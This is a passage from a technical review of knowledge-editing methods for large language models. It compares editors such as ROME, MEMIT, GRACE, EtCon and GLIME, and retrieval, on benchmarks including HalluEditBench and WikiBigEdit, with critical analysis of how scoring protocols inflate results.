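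A five-token window may create a different problem, because it will often leave out the subject's name. The model could then learn to associate the phrase "a significant portion of his life" with London for people other than Edelman. Zhou and colleagues checked for general damage with GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, but GLUE would probably not detect this error. Questions about where other people spent their lives would be a better test.

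### Overfitting to the edit prompt

When the edit prompt is short, a model can depend too much on it, because training includes no related question with a different answer. The edited model may then favour the edit's target where another answer is correct. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) introduced the *EVOKE* benchmark to test for this error.

EVOKE reorganizes and extends records from CounterFact, CounterFactPlus and RippleEdits. Each record has an edit, prompts that test recall, and questions for four overfitting tasks. For the edit that moves Tim Cook from Apple to Amazon, such questions could look like this:

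| Task | Question | Correct answer | Overfitted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop reasoning | In which city does Tim Cook's employer have its headquarters? | Seattle | Amazon |
| Prefix distraction | Tim Cook works for Amazon. Who employs Satya Nadella? | Microsoft | Amazon |
| Subject specificity | Who employs Satya Nadella? | Microsoft | Amazon |
| Relation specificity | In which city was Tim Cook born? | Mobile | Amazon |

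As *REACT* (2025) explains, the scoring compares the probabilities of the correct answer and the edit target, and an overfitted model assigns a higher probability to the target. This comparison can reveal overfitting even when the model would write neither answer. It shares a weakness with CounterFact's original criterion, since a model can pass without being likely to give the correct answer.

EVOKE's multi-hop task also required a correction to older data, because some prompts restricted the kind of answer so tightly that even an unedited model gave the right one a high probability. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) prefers EVOKE to benchmarks that test multi-hop reasoning with unfinished sentences, because EVOKE's complete questions are closer to what people ask a chat model.

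UnKE gives an example of an edit that becomes tied to the wording of its prompt, a problem that a test using only the original questions would miss. When Deng and colleagues raised the number of passages edited together from 1 to 64, the ROUGE-L score for reciting them rose from 98.7 to 99.5 on the original questions but fell from 77.7 to 60.5 on reworded ones.

Results also depend on which part of a statement the model is trained on. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on MQuAKE edits, computing the loss over either the complete statement or the target alone. On multi-hop questions, the new answer was more probable than the old one about equally often, in 71.7 and 71.3 percent of cases respectively. But the output matched the new answer exactly in 5.6 percent of cases after training on the complete statement, and in only 0.4 percent after training on the target alone. This fits the idea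 that training on the target alone produces a narrower edit.

### Edited facts in whole articles

In 2024, most tests still checked only a few tokens of output. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) instead had edited models write articles. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, one prompt asks for an article about the tower that includes its city, country and architect. Another asks for an article about the Champ de Mars, the park beside it. The articles should reflect the edit, keep other facts unchanged, and not contradict themselves or each other.

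Students first rated 72 articles on a seven-point scale. ROME's articles reflected the edit better than the unedited model's, but were worse on most other qualities. Rosati and colleagues then trained a smaller model on ratings by GPT-4 and human raters, and used it to score articles for 300 edits. These are its average scores for Llama-2-7B-chat, where 7 is best:

| Method | Reflects the edit | Keeps other facts | Articles agree with each other | Reads naturally |
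|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| IKE | 4.7 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 5.1 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| ROME | 5.4 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 6.2 |

The first two columns are for the article about the edited subject. The paper singles out ROME and MEMIT for changing too many other facts, but on this model constrained fine-tuning did almost as badly. Some of these changes are correct consequences of the edit. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, its country should change to Italy, but the scoring treats France as a fact to keep.

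Other changes cannot be justified in this way. When MEMIT changed Paul Guimard's birthplace to Russia, the model wrote about a Russian cosplayer of that name born in the 1980s. Another edited model attributed the iPod to Nintendo and, in the next sentence, to Apple. A short-answer test that stopped after "Russia" and "Nintendo" would have counted both edits as successes.

Short-answer scores predicted the article ratings very poorly. They correlated weakly with ratings of how well an article reflected the edit (0.10 to 0.17), and hardly at all with ratings for keeping other facts and avoiding contradictions (−0.08 to 0.05). Rosati and colleagues conclude that long articles test something that short answers don't.

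The errors in the articles support that conclusion better than the correlations do. Agreement among the human raters was weak (0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and noisy ratings lower any correlation. Short-answer scores are often close to the maximum, which leaves little variation to correlate with the ratings. The models are old, and the low correlations may not hold for newer ones.

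## Real errors and a stream of updates

Many of the studies so far inserted invented facts, and several applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model. A developer maintaining a deployed model has to correct real mistakes, and applies each correction to a model that already contains the earlier ones.

### Questions the model gets wrong

A right answer after an edit is weak evidence for the edit if the model would have given that answer anyway. To see how much this matters, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, scored Llama-2-7B on three common datasets before and after editing, in percent:

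| Method | WikiData-recent | zsRE | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 47.4 | 37.5 | 61.4 |
| FT-L | 56.3 | 53.8 | 66.7 |
| MEMIT | 97.1 | 95.9 | 94.7 |
| ROME | 97.4 | 96.9 | 95.9 |
| FT-M | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

FT-L's 66.7 percent on WikiBio looks like a moderate success until one sees that the unedited model scores only five points less.

The unedited scores probably overstate what the model knew. Yang and colleagues list this study among those that inherited teacher forcing, which also inflates unedited models' scores. Huang and colleagues therefore built HalluEditBench. Like QAEdit, it tests each model only on questions it has failed.

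The researchers took 143,557 triples from Wikidata in September 2024, covering 26 topics in nine domains such as art, health and technology. They dropped triples whose subject and relation had several possible objects, since a question about which country has diplomatic relations with Canada has many right answers. They used fixed rules to turn the remaining triples into questions, and kept the questions that a model answered wrongly. This gave between 12,619 and 14,366 errors for each of three chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B), from which they sampled about 2,000 per model.

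The benchmark counts any answer that disagrees with Wikidata as a hallucination, even one that used to be right. For example, a model that names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, instead of his successor Jakub Pachocki, is giving an outdated answer, not an invented one. The benchmark therefore mixes corrections of made-up facts with ordinary updates.

HalluEditBench scores five aspects of each edit. One edit corrects Llama-3-8B's answer about the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago:

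| Aspect | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | What is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? | El Cerro del Aripo |
| Generalization | Which country has El Cerro del Aripo as its highest point? | Trinidad and Tobago |
| Portability | In which mountain range is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago located? | Northern Range |
| Locality | What is the capital city of Trinidad and Tobago? | The same as before the edit |
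| Robustness | The user calls the answer wrong and asks whether El Cerro del Aripo is the highest point | Yes |

Generalization also covers rewordings, multiple-choice questions and other yes-or-no questions. Portability questions need up to six steps of reasoning, and the robustness challenge repeats for up to ten turns.

### Where the ranking departs from older benchmarks

FT-M, which had perfect or nearly perfect scores on the three older datasets, corrected only about 60 percent of the errors in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, close to its WILD scores on QAEdit. The rough order of efficacy across the three models, from worst to best, was FT-L, FT-M, MEMIT, ROME, LoRA, in-context editing and GRACE.

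GRACE ranks first here and last under WILD evaluation, most likely because of the prompts. HalluEditBench tests efficacy with the same questions that exposed the errors, so GRACE can recognize them, whereas WILD puts an instruction before the question. Differences in scoring may also contribute. Huang and colleagues report accuracy with the most probable token chosen at each step, but they don't specify where the output ended or how they compared it with the target.

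GRACE's success is narrow, since it did worse than the unedited model on every form of the generalization questions. If it had simply failed to retrieve the stored fact, its score would have matched the unedited model's, so it must have made some answers worse. Apart from in-context editing, the other editors raised generalization only slightly or lowered it.

GRACE also had the lowest locality of all seven methods on Llama-2-7B, although Yang and colleagues found that it left every unrelated answer unchanged. Yang's locality prompts are unrelated to the edit, while Huang's test another fact about the same subject and so are much more likely to trigger a stored edit. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, every method except FT-M and in-context editing kept fewer than 40 percent of the answers to Huang's prompts. Huang's test is more useful because a developer who corrects one fact about a company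 would want the model to keep its other facts about that company.

Most editors scored below the unedited model on portability questions, which take two to six steps. Huang and colleagues suggest that models memorize the answers to such questions instead of reasoning from single facts. But some of the questions don't require the edited fact, which makes these results harder to interpret. Before its edit, Llama-3-8B named someone called Vincenzo as the founder of Fiat, where the correct answer is Giovanni Agnelli. The follow-up questions ask for the founder's nationality, the capital of his country and a famous ancient structure there. A model that still named Vincenzo as the founder could answer "Italian", "Rome" and "Colosseum".

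In the robustness test, every method's score fell sharply over the ten turns on Llama-2-7B, while the scores of ROME and MEMIT stayed roughly steady on the other two models. Ma and colleagues' doubt tests used only Llama-2 chat models, so some of the fragility they found may come from those models and not from editing. The evidence is limited because the correct response to Huang's challenge is always "Yes", so a model that agrees with whatever the question proposes would pass.

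### A thousand corrections in one model

HalluEditBench doesn't test what happens as corrections accumulate. Yang and colleagues did, with 1,000 QAEdit questions that all three of their unedited models had failed. They made the edits one after another in the same model. The table gives reliability in percent, with the synthetic score first and the WILD score second, and then locality under WILD for the three models in the same order:

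| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 97.3 → 53.1 | 96.0 → 45.4 | 92.5 → 22.9 | 7.2, 20.4, 0.4 |
| MEND | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | not run | 0.0, 0.0 |
| ROME | 11.4 → 0.1 | 5.9 → 0.1 | 3.4 → 0.1 | 0.1, 2.8, 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 5.7 → 0.2 | 5.8 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| GRACE | 37.0 → 1.5 | 41.6 → 1.8 | 36.8 → 2.2 | 100, 100, 100 |
| WISE | 80.2 → 19.5 | 73.5 → 6.0 | 52.6 → 7.2 | 18.4, 0.3, 10.4 |

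Under WILD, FT-M averages 40.5 percent. The paper's text gives 9.3 percent as the average for the other methods, but that figure matches the table only if it includes FT-M. Without FT-M, the average is about 2.8 percent. GRACE's perfect scores account for most of the 21.3 percent average locality, while the other five methods leave about 4 percent of unrelated answers unchanged.

For ROME, MEMIT and MEND, accumulated edits clearly cause the failure. These methods fail even with a bare prompt and teacher forcing, while their single edits succeeded a third to two thirds of the time under WILD. The collapse is less severe on CounterFact, where ROME still gets 26.5 to 48.4 percent of tokens right under synthetic evaluation, though at most 13.1 percent of its answers pass under WILD.

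The accumulation of edits explains much less of the low scores for WISE and GRACE, which did about as badly under WILD after a single edit. On the synthetic test, however, GRACE falls from at least 98 percent after one edit to around 40 percent after 1,000. It scored about the same on reworded questions after single edits, so it has probably stopped retrieving the stored facts even for the original wording.

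On all three models, the scoring protocol affects FT-M's score more than the accumulation of edits does. The most extreme case is zsRE with Llama-3-8b, where FT-M scores 87.9 percent under synthetic evaluation and 1.3 percent under WILD after the same 1,000 edits. A developer who relied on the synthetic score would ship a model that almost never answers the test questions acceptably.

Yang and colleagues attribute FT-M's relative success to its training on the model's current weights. MEND relies on an auxiliary network trained for the original model, and ROME and MEMIT use statistics from the original model, neither of which matches the model after hundreds of edits. This explains why new FT-M edits succeed, but not why so many old ones survive hundreds of later edits. Although FT-M's edits are reliable, it preserves only 0.4 percent of unrelated answers on Llama-3-8b.

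### How later batches erase earlier ones

To track the decline, Yang and colleagues divided 100 QAEdit questions into five batches of 20. They used MEMIT to edit the batches into Llama-3-8b one at a time, retesting all earlier batches after each one. Reliability on the first batch started high but fell quickly as more batches were added, and later batches started with lower reliability. So well before 1,000 edits, the model was losing old edits and MEMIT was getting worse at making new ones.

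The effect of batch size depended on the editing method. MEMIT did best with all the edits in a single batch, perhaps because fewer separate updates mean fewer chances to overwrite earlier edits. FT-M did best with one edit at a time and got much worse as the batches grew. MEND scored zero at every batch size.

The difference probably comes from how each method combines edits. MEMIT works out the change each fact needs and then fits all the changes in a batch together, balancing them against one another, but it doesn't do this for edits from earlier batches. FT-M minimizes the average loss over a batch, which can fall even if some of the facts never become the model's top answer. With only one fact in each batch, FT-M can't lower that average by fitting some facts at the expense of others.

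In this test, both methods scored below 30 percent after 1,000 edits at every batch size. But this result doesn't hold for all editing. MEMIT did far better after 1,000 CounterFact edits in Park's study, which used short targets and a criterion that allowed repetition. AlphaEdit, a newer method, still answered most of Gu's zsRE questions correctly after sequential edits, though those questions were easier.

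### Half a million changes from Wikidata

A thousand edits is still a small number for a model that should stay up to date. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) collected 506,035 question-answer pairs for *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* by comparing successive snapshots of Wikidata from February to July 2024. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, has eight intervals of 26,790 to 121,754 pairs each. The pipeline is automatic, so it can add new intervals as Wikidata changes.

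The pipeline finds triples that are new or different in the later snapshot and removes ambiguous ones, such as those with several possible objects. GPT-3.5 then writes a question for each remaining triple. Every update also comes with a reworded question and a version in the voice of a character such as a pirate, a detective or a caveman. A locality question covers a similar subject and relation with a different answer. When the object of one update is the subject of another, the pipeline also makes a two-step question. For example, it can combine "podcast is named after the iPod" and "the iPod is made by Apple" into a question about who makes the thing that podcasts are named after.

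Wikidata often changes because someone adds or corrects an old fact, not because the world has changed. One WikiBigEdit question is about the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who lived about nine centuries ago, so a volunteer must have added or corrected the entry. WikiBigEdit therefore tests adding obscure facts as well as replacing outdated ones. The five models in the study did worse on entities that are rare in a large body of training text. Wikipedia page views, one of the popularity measures that Ma and colleagues used, did not consistently predict accuracy.

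The editing methods ROME, a corrected version of ROME, and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates on Llama-2-7b, much as in Yang's study. WISE did not collapse, but its accuracy fell to that of the unedited model within 10,000 updates, or about 2 percent of the benchmark.

### Retrieval and continual fine-tuning

Thede and colleagues compared these editors with retrieval-augmented generation, which leaves the model alone and looks up relevant text for each question. Their system stored every update as a question with its answer, found the two stored questions closest in meaning to the user's, and put both pairs in the prompt. The table gives the range of average accuracy over the five models, in percent:

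| Test | Before any update | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 40.6–49.9 | 95.1–99.3 |
| Reworded question | 38.6–47.7 | 82.0–86.2 |
| Question in a character's voice | 33.1–41.2 | 69.3–74.8 |
| Two-step question | 34.9–44.3 | 44.8–51.9 |
| Locality question | 40.5–48.6 | 49.3–57.0 |

Retrieval scores near-perfectly on the original questions because its memory contains those exact questions with their answers. The reworded questions are a fairer test, and retrieval still does far better on them than any editor. Its accuracy on older updates falls as the memory fills with similar entries, but less than the editors' accuracy falls as edits accumulate. Retrieval at most doubles the time it takes to answer.

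Retrieval's main weakness is two-step questions. A question about who makes the thing that podcasts are named after doesn't mention the iPod, so a similarity search is unlikely to find the entry about Apple. The system found both required facts for only 10 percent of these questions, and even then the models seldom combined them. Retrieval therefore solves the storage problem that ROME and MEMIT can't, but not the reasoning problem that edited models show in portability tests.

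The accuracy figures may include credit for partly correct answers. Before any update, the models scored between 41 and 50 percent on the original questions, yet Thede and colleagues describe 82 percent of those questions as unsolved. "Accuracy" may be a match ratio, the share of answer tokens predicted correctly, because the study builds on EasyEdit, which at the time scored answers that way under teacher forcing. Or a question may count as unsolved if any of the five models fails it. If the scores include partial credit, an editor that falls back to the unedited level has retained even less than its 40 or 50 percent implies.

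Fine-tuning with LoRA also outperformed the specialized editors at scale, without slowing the model down. It learned new facts well for roughly 100,000 updates, then its accuracy fell to the unedited level or below. Thede and colleagues then tried merging, which averages the new LoRA weights with the previous ones after each interval, using a weight of 0.25. With merging, LoRA learned more slowly at first but overtook the plain version after about 100,000 updates and forgot very little. Later training sometimes improved its answers on earlier updates.

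The comparison does not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the schedule. LoRA made ten passes through all the updates in an interval, at least 26,790 facts at a time, whereas ROME can make only one edit at a time. Yang's experiment with MEMIT showed that facts interfere less when a method fits them together than when it adds them in sequence. But this hardly matters to a developer who can wait a few weeks between updates, because they don't have to make the updates one at a time. Editing is more clearly useful when a correction can't wait.

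### Smaller tests in 2026

More recent work has used WikiBigEdit with far fewer edits. *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an editor with a side memory like WISE's. The editor also checks its own edits, and when too many answers from one part of the memory are wrong, it deletes that part and retrains a replacement on the failed examples. This addresses the problem of later edits spoiling earlier ones, but the main comparison stops at 1,000 edits, about 0.2 percent of the number in WikiBigEdit.

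Its reliability score tests the final model on every edit in the sequence:

$$\text{Rel} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f_N(x_n)=y_n\right],$$

where $f_N$ is the model after all $N$ edits, $x_n$ is an edit prompt and $y_n$ its target answer. As defined, the score gives no credit for part of an answer, which makes it stricter than the match ratio. The formula leaves open whether the model has to build on its own earlier tokens, and the code extends EasyEdit, so the results need not be comparable with WILD scores. The overall score is the geometric mean of reliability, generalization and locality, which drops to zero if any one of them does. An editor such as GRACE therefore can't make up for poor generalization with perfect locality.

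Wang and colleagues report gains of 10 to 30 percent in editing accuracy across several model families. They also give an example of a failure that they attribute to earlier methods such as WISE and GRACE. After an edit that dated the launch of an athletics competition to 2006, the model answered "2006" when asked about the release of a programme's fifth season, which came out in 2017. Accumulated edits can damage locality in this way, by making the target of one edit the answer to a different question.

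*CrispEdit* has the clearer scoring protocol, and its WILD results on WikiBigEdit show that newer editors can handle a few thousand real updates. But the tests with half a million updates used older editors, which failed long before the end.

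## Methods designed for or compared under free generation

Most editors train a model with teacher forcing, and the synthetic test scores it the same way. When the edited model generates an answer on its own, it may start with a word that it wasn't trained to continue from. Methods that avoid this mismatch between training and generation should lose less performance under realistic tests. CoRE and synthetic document finetuning change the text given to the model during an edit, while EtCon trains the edited model on its own generated answers.

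### EtCon: an edit followed by reinforcement learning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EtCon*, divide the work into an edit stage and a consolidation stage. The edit stage is a cautious form of fine-tuning:

1. The unedited model writes out step-by-step reasoning for the question. Its prompt includes the target answer, so the reasoning can lead up to it.
2. The researchers put the target answer at the end of this text and discard reasoning that clearly contradicts it.
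3. They train part of five feed-forward layers on the result, one edit after another in the same model.

The training loss limits how far each edit can go:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid S_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid S_t)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(r_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big)\Big].$$

Here $a_t$ is a token of the training text and $S_t$ is everything before it. The ratio $r_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability before the current edit, and $\epsilon$ is 0.6. Once a token is 1.6 times as probable as it was before the edit, the loss no longer raises its probability.

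The consolidation stage uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method. The model writes eight complete answers to each edited question, and simple rules give each answer a reward. A final answer that matches the target earns 0.7, the absence of surplus text 0.15, reasoning that agrees with the answer 0.1, and the required format 0.05. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average of its group:

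$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} R_j .$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its state after the edit stage.

Li and colleagues tested 1,000 sequential edits per dataset. They told the model to reason step by step, let it write until it stopped, and had GPT-4.1 mark the answer. These are the reliability scores in percent:

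| Method | Llama-3-8B: zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit | Qwen2.5-7B: zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.8 | 0.6 | 12.7 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 9.8 |
| FT-M | 16.6 | 27.9 | 34.1 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 14.6 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7 | 61.0 | 18.2 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 4.3 | 1.3 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| GRACE | 5.5 | 2.1 | 15.4 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 14.2 |
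| EtCon | 73.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 69.4 | 59.6 | 75.1 |

EtCon leads by at least 36 points in every comparison except CounterFact with Llama-3, where AlphaEdit trails it by about 6. EtCon scores 8 to 16 points lower on reworded questions than on the edit prompts, and its accuracy on unrelated questions is 4 to 11 points below the unedited model's. When the researchers raised the number of zsRE edits to 3,000, reliability on Llama-3 fell from 73.5 to 58.2 percent.

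The comparison favours EtCon in two ways. Consolidation revisits all the edits together, while the other methods apply each edit without revisiting it. The test prompt also asks for step-by-step reasoning, which EtCon's training text contains and the other methods' training text usually doesn't.

### What each stage contributes

Adding consolidation to other editors gives a fairer comparison. These are the reliability scores in percent:

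| Starting model | Dataset | Before consolidation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, unedited | zsRE | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3, FT-M | zsRE | 16.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3, AlphaEdit | zsRE | 18.7 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3, EtCon's edit stage | CounterFact | 3.3 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5, FT-M | QAEdit | 14.6 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit | QAEdit | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Consolidation provides most of the gain. Li and colleagues argue that the edit stores the fact and consolidation teaches the model to use it. But the figures fit equally well with another explanation, that consolidation may teach most of the fact while the edit only makes the target probable enough to appear occasionally among the eight answers. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This would explain why consolidation does so little for an unedited model. A teacher-forced score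 after the edit stage would help decide between the two explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

Removing either of the smaller rewards also lowers reliability on CounterFact, from 67.1 percent to 51.6 percent without the reward for consistency and to 56.1 percent without the one for clean output. One edit changes the citizenship of the football manager Fernando Santos to the United States. A model trained without the consistency reward arrived at Portugal in its reasoning, then answered with the United States and added a correction within the answer. Another model, trained without the clean-output reward, named both countries. Both models earned the reward for the target while keeping the old fact.

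Even the full method has trouble with facts that depend on an edit. On MQuAKE, Qwen2.5 correctly answered 54.1 percent of direct questions about the edited facts, but only 24.2 percent of two-step questions and 14.6 percent of three-step ones.

Consolidation is also slow. The edit stage takes about 6 seconds per fact, but 15 consolidation steps take around an hour. At that speed, the full run of 100 steps for 1,000 edits takes almost seven hours, apparently on eight high-end processors. An urgent correction would hardly work until that run ends, judging by the 3.3 percent result after the edit stage alone.

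### GLIME: protecting the model's ordinary writing

GLIME, the method of Jung and colleagues, never trains the model on its own answers. It fine-tunes the model on each new fact and tries to prevent the damage that makes free generation fail. For an edit prompt $x$ with target $y^{\text{new}}$, it minimizes

$$-\log p_\theta(y^{\text{new}} \mid x)\;-\;\log \sigma\big(\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid u) - \log p_\theta(y^- \mid u)\big)\;+\;0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}} .$$

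The first term trains the model on the new fact. In the second, $u$ is a user's question from a general dataset, $y^+$ is the better of two replies to it, $y^-$ is the worse, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The questions are unrelated to the edits (one asks about treatments for premature greying), so this "preference optimization" does not train the model to prefer the new answer to the old one. The third term repeats the training on three earlier edits. GLIME also removes any part of each update that lies along the stored directions of earlier updates, so that new facts interfere less with old ones.

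Jung and colleagues made all the edits in a dataset one by one and then tested the final model. The table gives reliability in percent, with teacher forcing first and free generation second:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: MQuAKE | zsRE | Qwen2.5-7B: MQuAKE | zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 31.0 → 3.5 | 37.8 → 2.1 | 34.9 → 5.0 | 41.4 → 2.4 |
| WISE | 47.9 → 19.3 | 37.9 → 7.3 | 51.2 → 27.4 | 46.3 → 23.1 |
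| AlphaEdit | 91.2 → 60.4 | 88.2 → 53.8 | 98.6 → 20.1 | 98.4 → 35.4 |
| GLIME | 93.7 → 83.0 | 91.5 → 67.0 | 95.8 → 77.2 | 94.8 → 41.7 |

On MQuAKE, GLIME narrows the gap between teacher-forced and free-generation scores to between 11 and 19 points. On zsRE with Qwen2.5, the gap is still 53 points, with a teacher-forced score of almost 95 percent.

The free-generation test changes the prompt as well as the decoding, since it puts each prompt after the word "Question:" in the model's chat format. This probably explains why Qwen2.5 edited with AlphaEdit gives the target for 20.1 percent of MQuAKE's edit prompts but 38.9 percent of the reworded ones. The edit prompts are unfinished sentences, which look odd after "Question:", while the reworded ones are questions.

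The scoring is lenient because an answer passes if the target appears anywhere in the first 16 tokens. After an edit that changed the film director Frank R. Strayer's citizenship to Canadian, a model edited with WISE wrote "Canada" over and over. Jung and colleagues list this output as a failure, but it would pass under their scoring rule. The leniency makes only a modest difference for GLIME, whose reliability on MQuAKE with Llama-3.1 was 83.0 percent under this rule and 77.5 percent when GPT-4o judged the answers.

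GLIME harms other knowledge more than the paper suggests. In free generation on Llama-3.1, it answers 37.9 percent of MQuAKE's unrelated questions correctly, while GRACE answers 71.4 percent correctly. GRACE matches the unedited model on those questions under teacher forcing. If the unedited model would also score about 71 percent in free generation, GLIME loses almost half of those correct answers.

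### Fine-tuning as a baseline

GLIME without its safeguards is ordinary fine-tuning of a few layers, so the paper's ablation also tests how well carefully configured fine-tuning works. These are free-generation scores on MQuAKE with Llama-3.1, in percent. The last column gives scores on multiple-choice questions about the edited facts.

| Training | Edit prompt | Reworded | Unrelated questions | Multiple choice |
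|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 15.8 | 12.0 | 14.1 | 9.8 |
| With replay of old edits | 62.4 | 61.5 | 13.7 | 6.3 |
| With restricted update directions | 52.8 | 53.3 | 25.9 | 31.3 |
| With preference pairs | 59.7 | 60.1 | 39.1 | 53.0 |
| With all three (GLIME) | 83.0 | 80.0 | 37.9 | 63.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 60.4 | 51.4 | 20.9 | 43.4 |

In this test, fine-tuning with preference pairs as the only safeguard matches AlphaEdit, a leading specialized editor, on the edit prompts and beats it on everything else in the table. Fine-tuning with replay alone does as well on the edit prompts but causes severe damage elsewhere.

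The baseline that Jung and colleagues label as fine-tuning is FT-L, the predecessor of FT-M. FT-L scores 3.5 percent, far below the simplest version in their ablation. Using FT-L as the only fine-tuning baseline therefore makes fine-tuning look much weaker than it is. In the study by Yang and colleagues, FT-M was the best of six methods after 1,000 QAEdit edits. With consolidation added, FT-M comes within about 11 points of EtCon on zsRE with Llama-3.

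Fine-tuning sometimes does worse than other editing methods. In *CrispEdit*'s zsRE test, it scored more than 20 points below AlphaEdit. As on WikiBigEdit, the update schedule may matter as much as the method.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A developer could also leave the model unchanged and supply the new fact with the question. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve editing methods with a simple system of this kind, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR). SCR stores the new facts as text and finds those closest in meaning to the user's question. The model then picks the one that fits or rejects them all, and answers with the chosen fact, if any, in its prompt.

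The researchers edited whole datasets in sequence, let the models generate up to 50 tokens, and used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in percent. ICE and IKE are in-context methods that always receive the right fact, and IKE adds worked examples.

| Method | zsRE: edit prompt | Reworded | Portability | WikiData counterfactuals: edit prompt | Reworded | Portability |
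|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.6 | 30.5 | 25.6 | 8.1 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 46.4 | 88.2 | 87.0 | 32.9 |
| ICE | 74.8 | 72.8 | 53.8 | 75.7 | 73.5 | 49.2 |
| IKE | 95.9 | 97.7 | 52.4 | 60.1 | 58.3 | 33.8 |

The gap is widest on portability, which is tested with questions that depend on the edited fact. The models answered roughly a third to a half of these correctly with the fact in the prompt, but fewer than one in ten after AlphaEdit's weight edits. SCR has to find the fact itself and still comes close to the methods that are given it. In WikiBigEdit's retrieval comparison, stored text also had a large advantage, but a smaller one on questions that need two separate facts.

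The locality scores from this benchmark are harder to use. He et al. define locality as the share of answers that stay the same after editing. By that definition the unedited model would score 100 percent, but their table gives it 14.3 percent on zsRE, so the figures must measure agreement with the dataset's answers.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion, but this isn't independent confirmation, because it shares four authors and most of its results with the earlier benchmark paper, which it doesn't cite. The later paper drops ICE and IKE and adds a theoretical argument, more tests of general ability, and two larger models.

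The claim that SCR beats every weight editor holds for averages over the four measures but not for each score. In one of the new results, after a single zsRE edit on Qwen3-14B, ROME gave the target for 68.5 percent of edit prompts and SCR for only 49.3 percent, though SCR had the better average. With the whole dataset stored, SCR rose to 85.4 percent while ROME fell to 0.1 percent.

Surprisingly, retrieval improves when the memory holds more facts, probably because of the checking step. With one fact in memory, the model has to classify that fact as relevant or not. With several candidates, it picks the best match instead. Qwen3-14B may have rejected relevant facts when the memory held only one, which would be a fault of that prompt and not of retrieval in general.

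### Models that reason before they answer

Both papers also report edits to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to write out its reasoning. On 100 zsRE facts, reliability for single edits was 43 percent with AlphaEdit, 36 percent with ROME and 85 percent with SCR. When the edits were made in sequence, it was 46 percent with AlphaEdit, 1 percent with ROME and 90 percent with SCR.

He and colleagues describe edited models that begin with the new answer and then abandon it. One edit changed the father of Eteocles, a figure in Greek myth, to Dagobert. The model wrote "Dagobert? Wait, no" and eventually answered Clovis I, which is neither the old answer nor the new one. Another model first gave the edit's invented name for Kanye West's child, then began discussing a film character.

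AlphaEdit scored 83 to 84 percent on the ordinary Llama-3.1 model after 1 to 200 edits. The loss on the reasoning model looks large by comparison, but the ordinary model was limited to 50 tokens of output and the reasoning model to 1,024. An old fact has more chances to reappear in a longer output, so the higher limit might have lowered the ordinary model's score too.

EtCon's result suggests that editing can work in reasoning models. After 1,000 zsRE edits to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Li and colleagues measured 88.6 percent reliability. This isn't directly comparable with AlphaEdit's 46 percent, because the base model and the judge differ. Still, EtCon rewards the answer the model reaches after its reasoning, which is where the other edits tend to fail. The score fell to 53.5 percent on reworded questions, and only 17.0 percent of answers to unrelated questions were correct.

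Editing can also damage a model's reasoning. The unedited DeepSeek model averaged 53.5 percent on five sets of math problems. After 100 edits, it averaged 53.1 percent with AlphaEdit and zero with ROME.

### What the theoretical argument assumes

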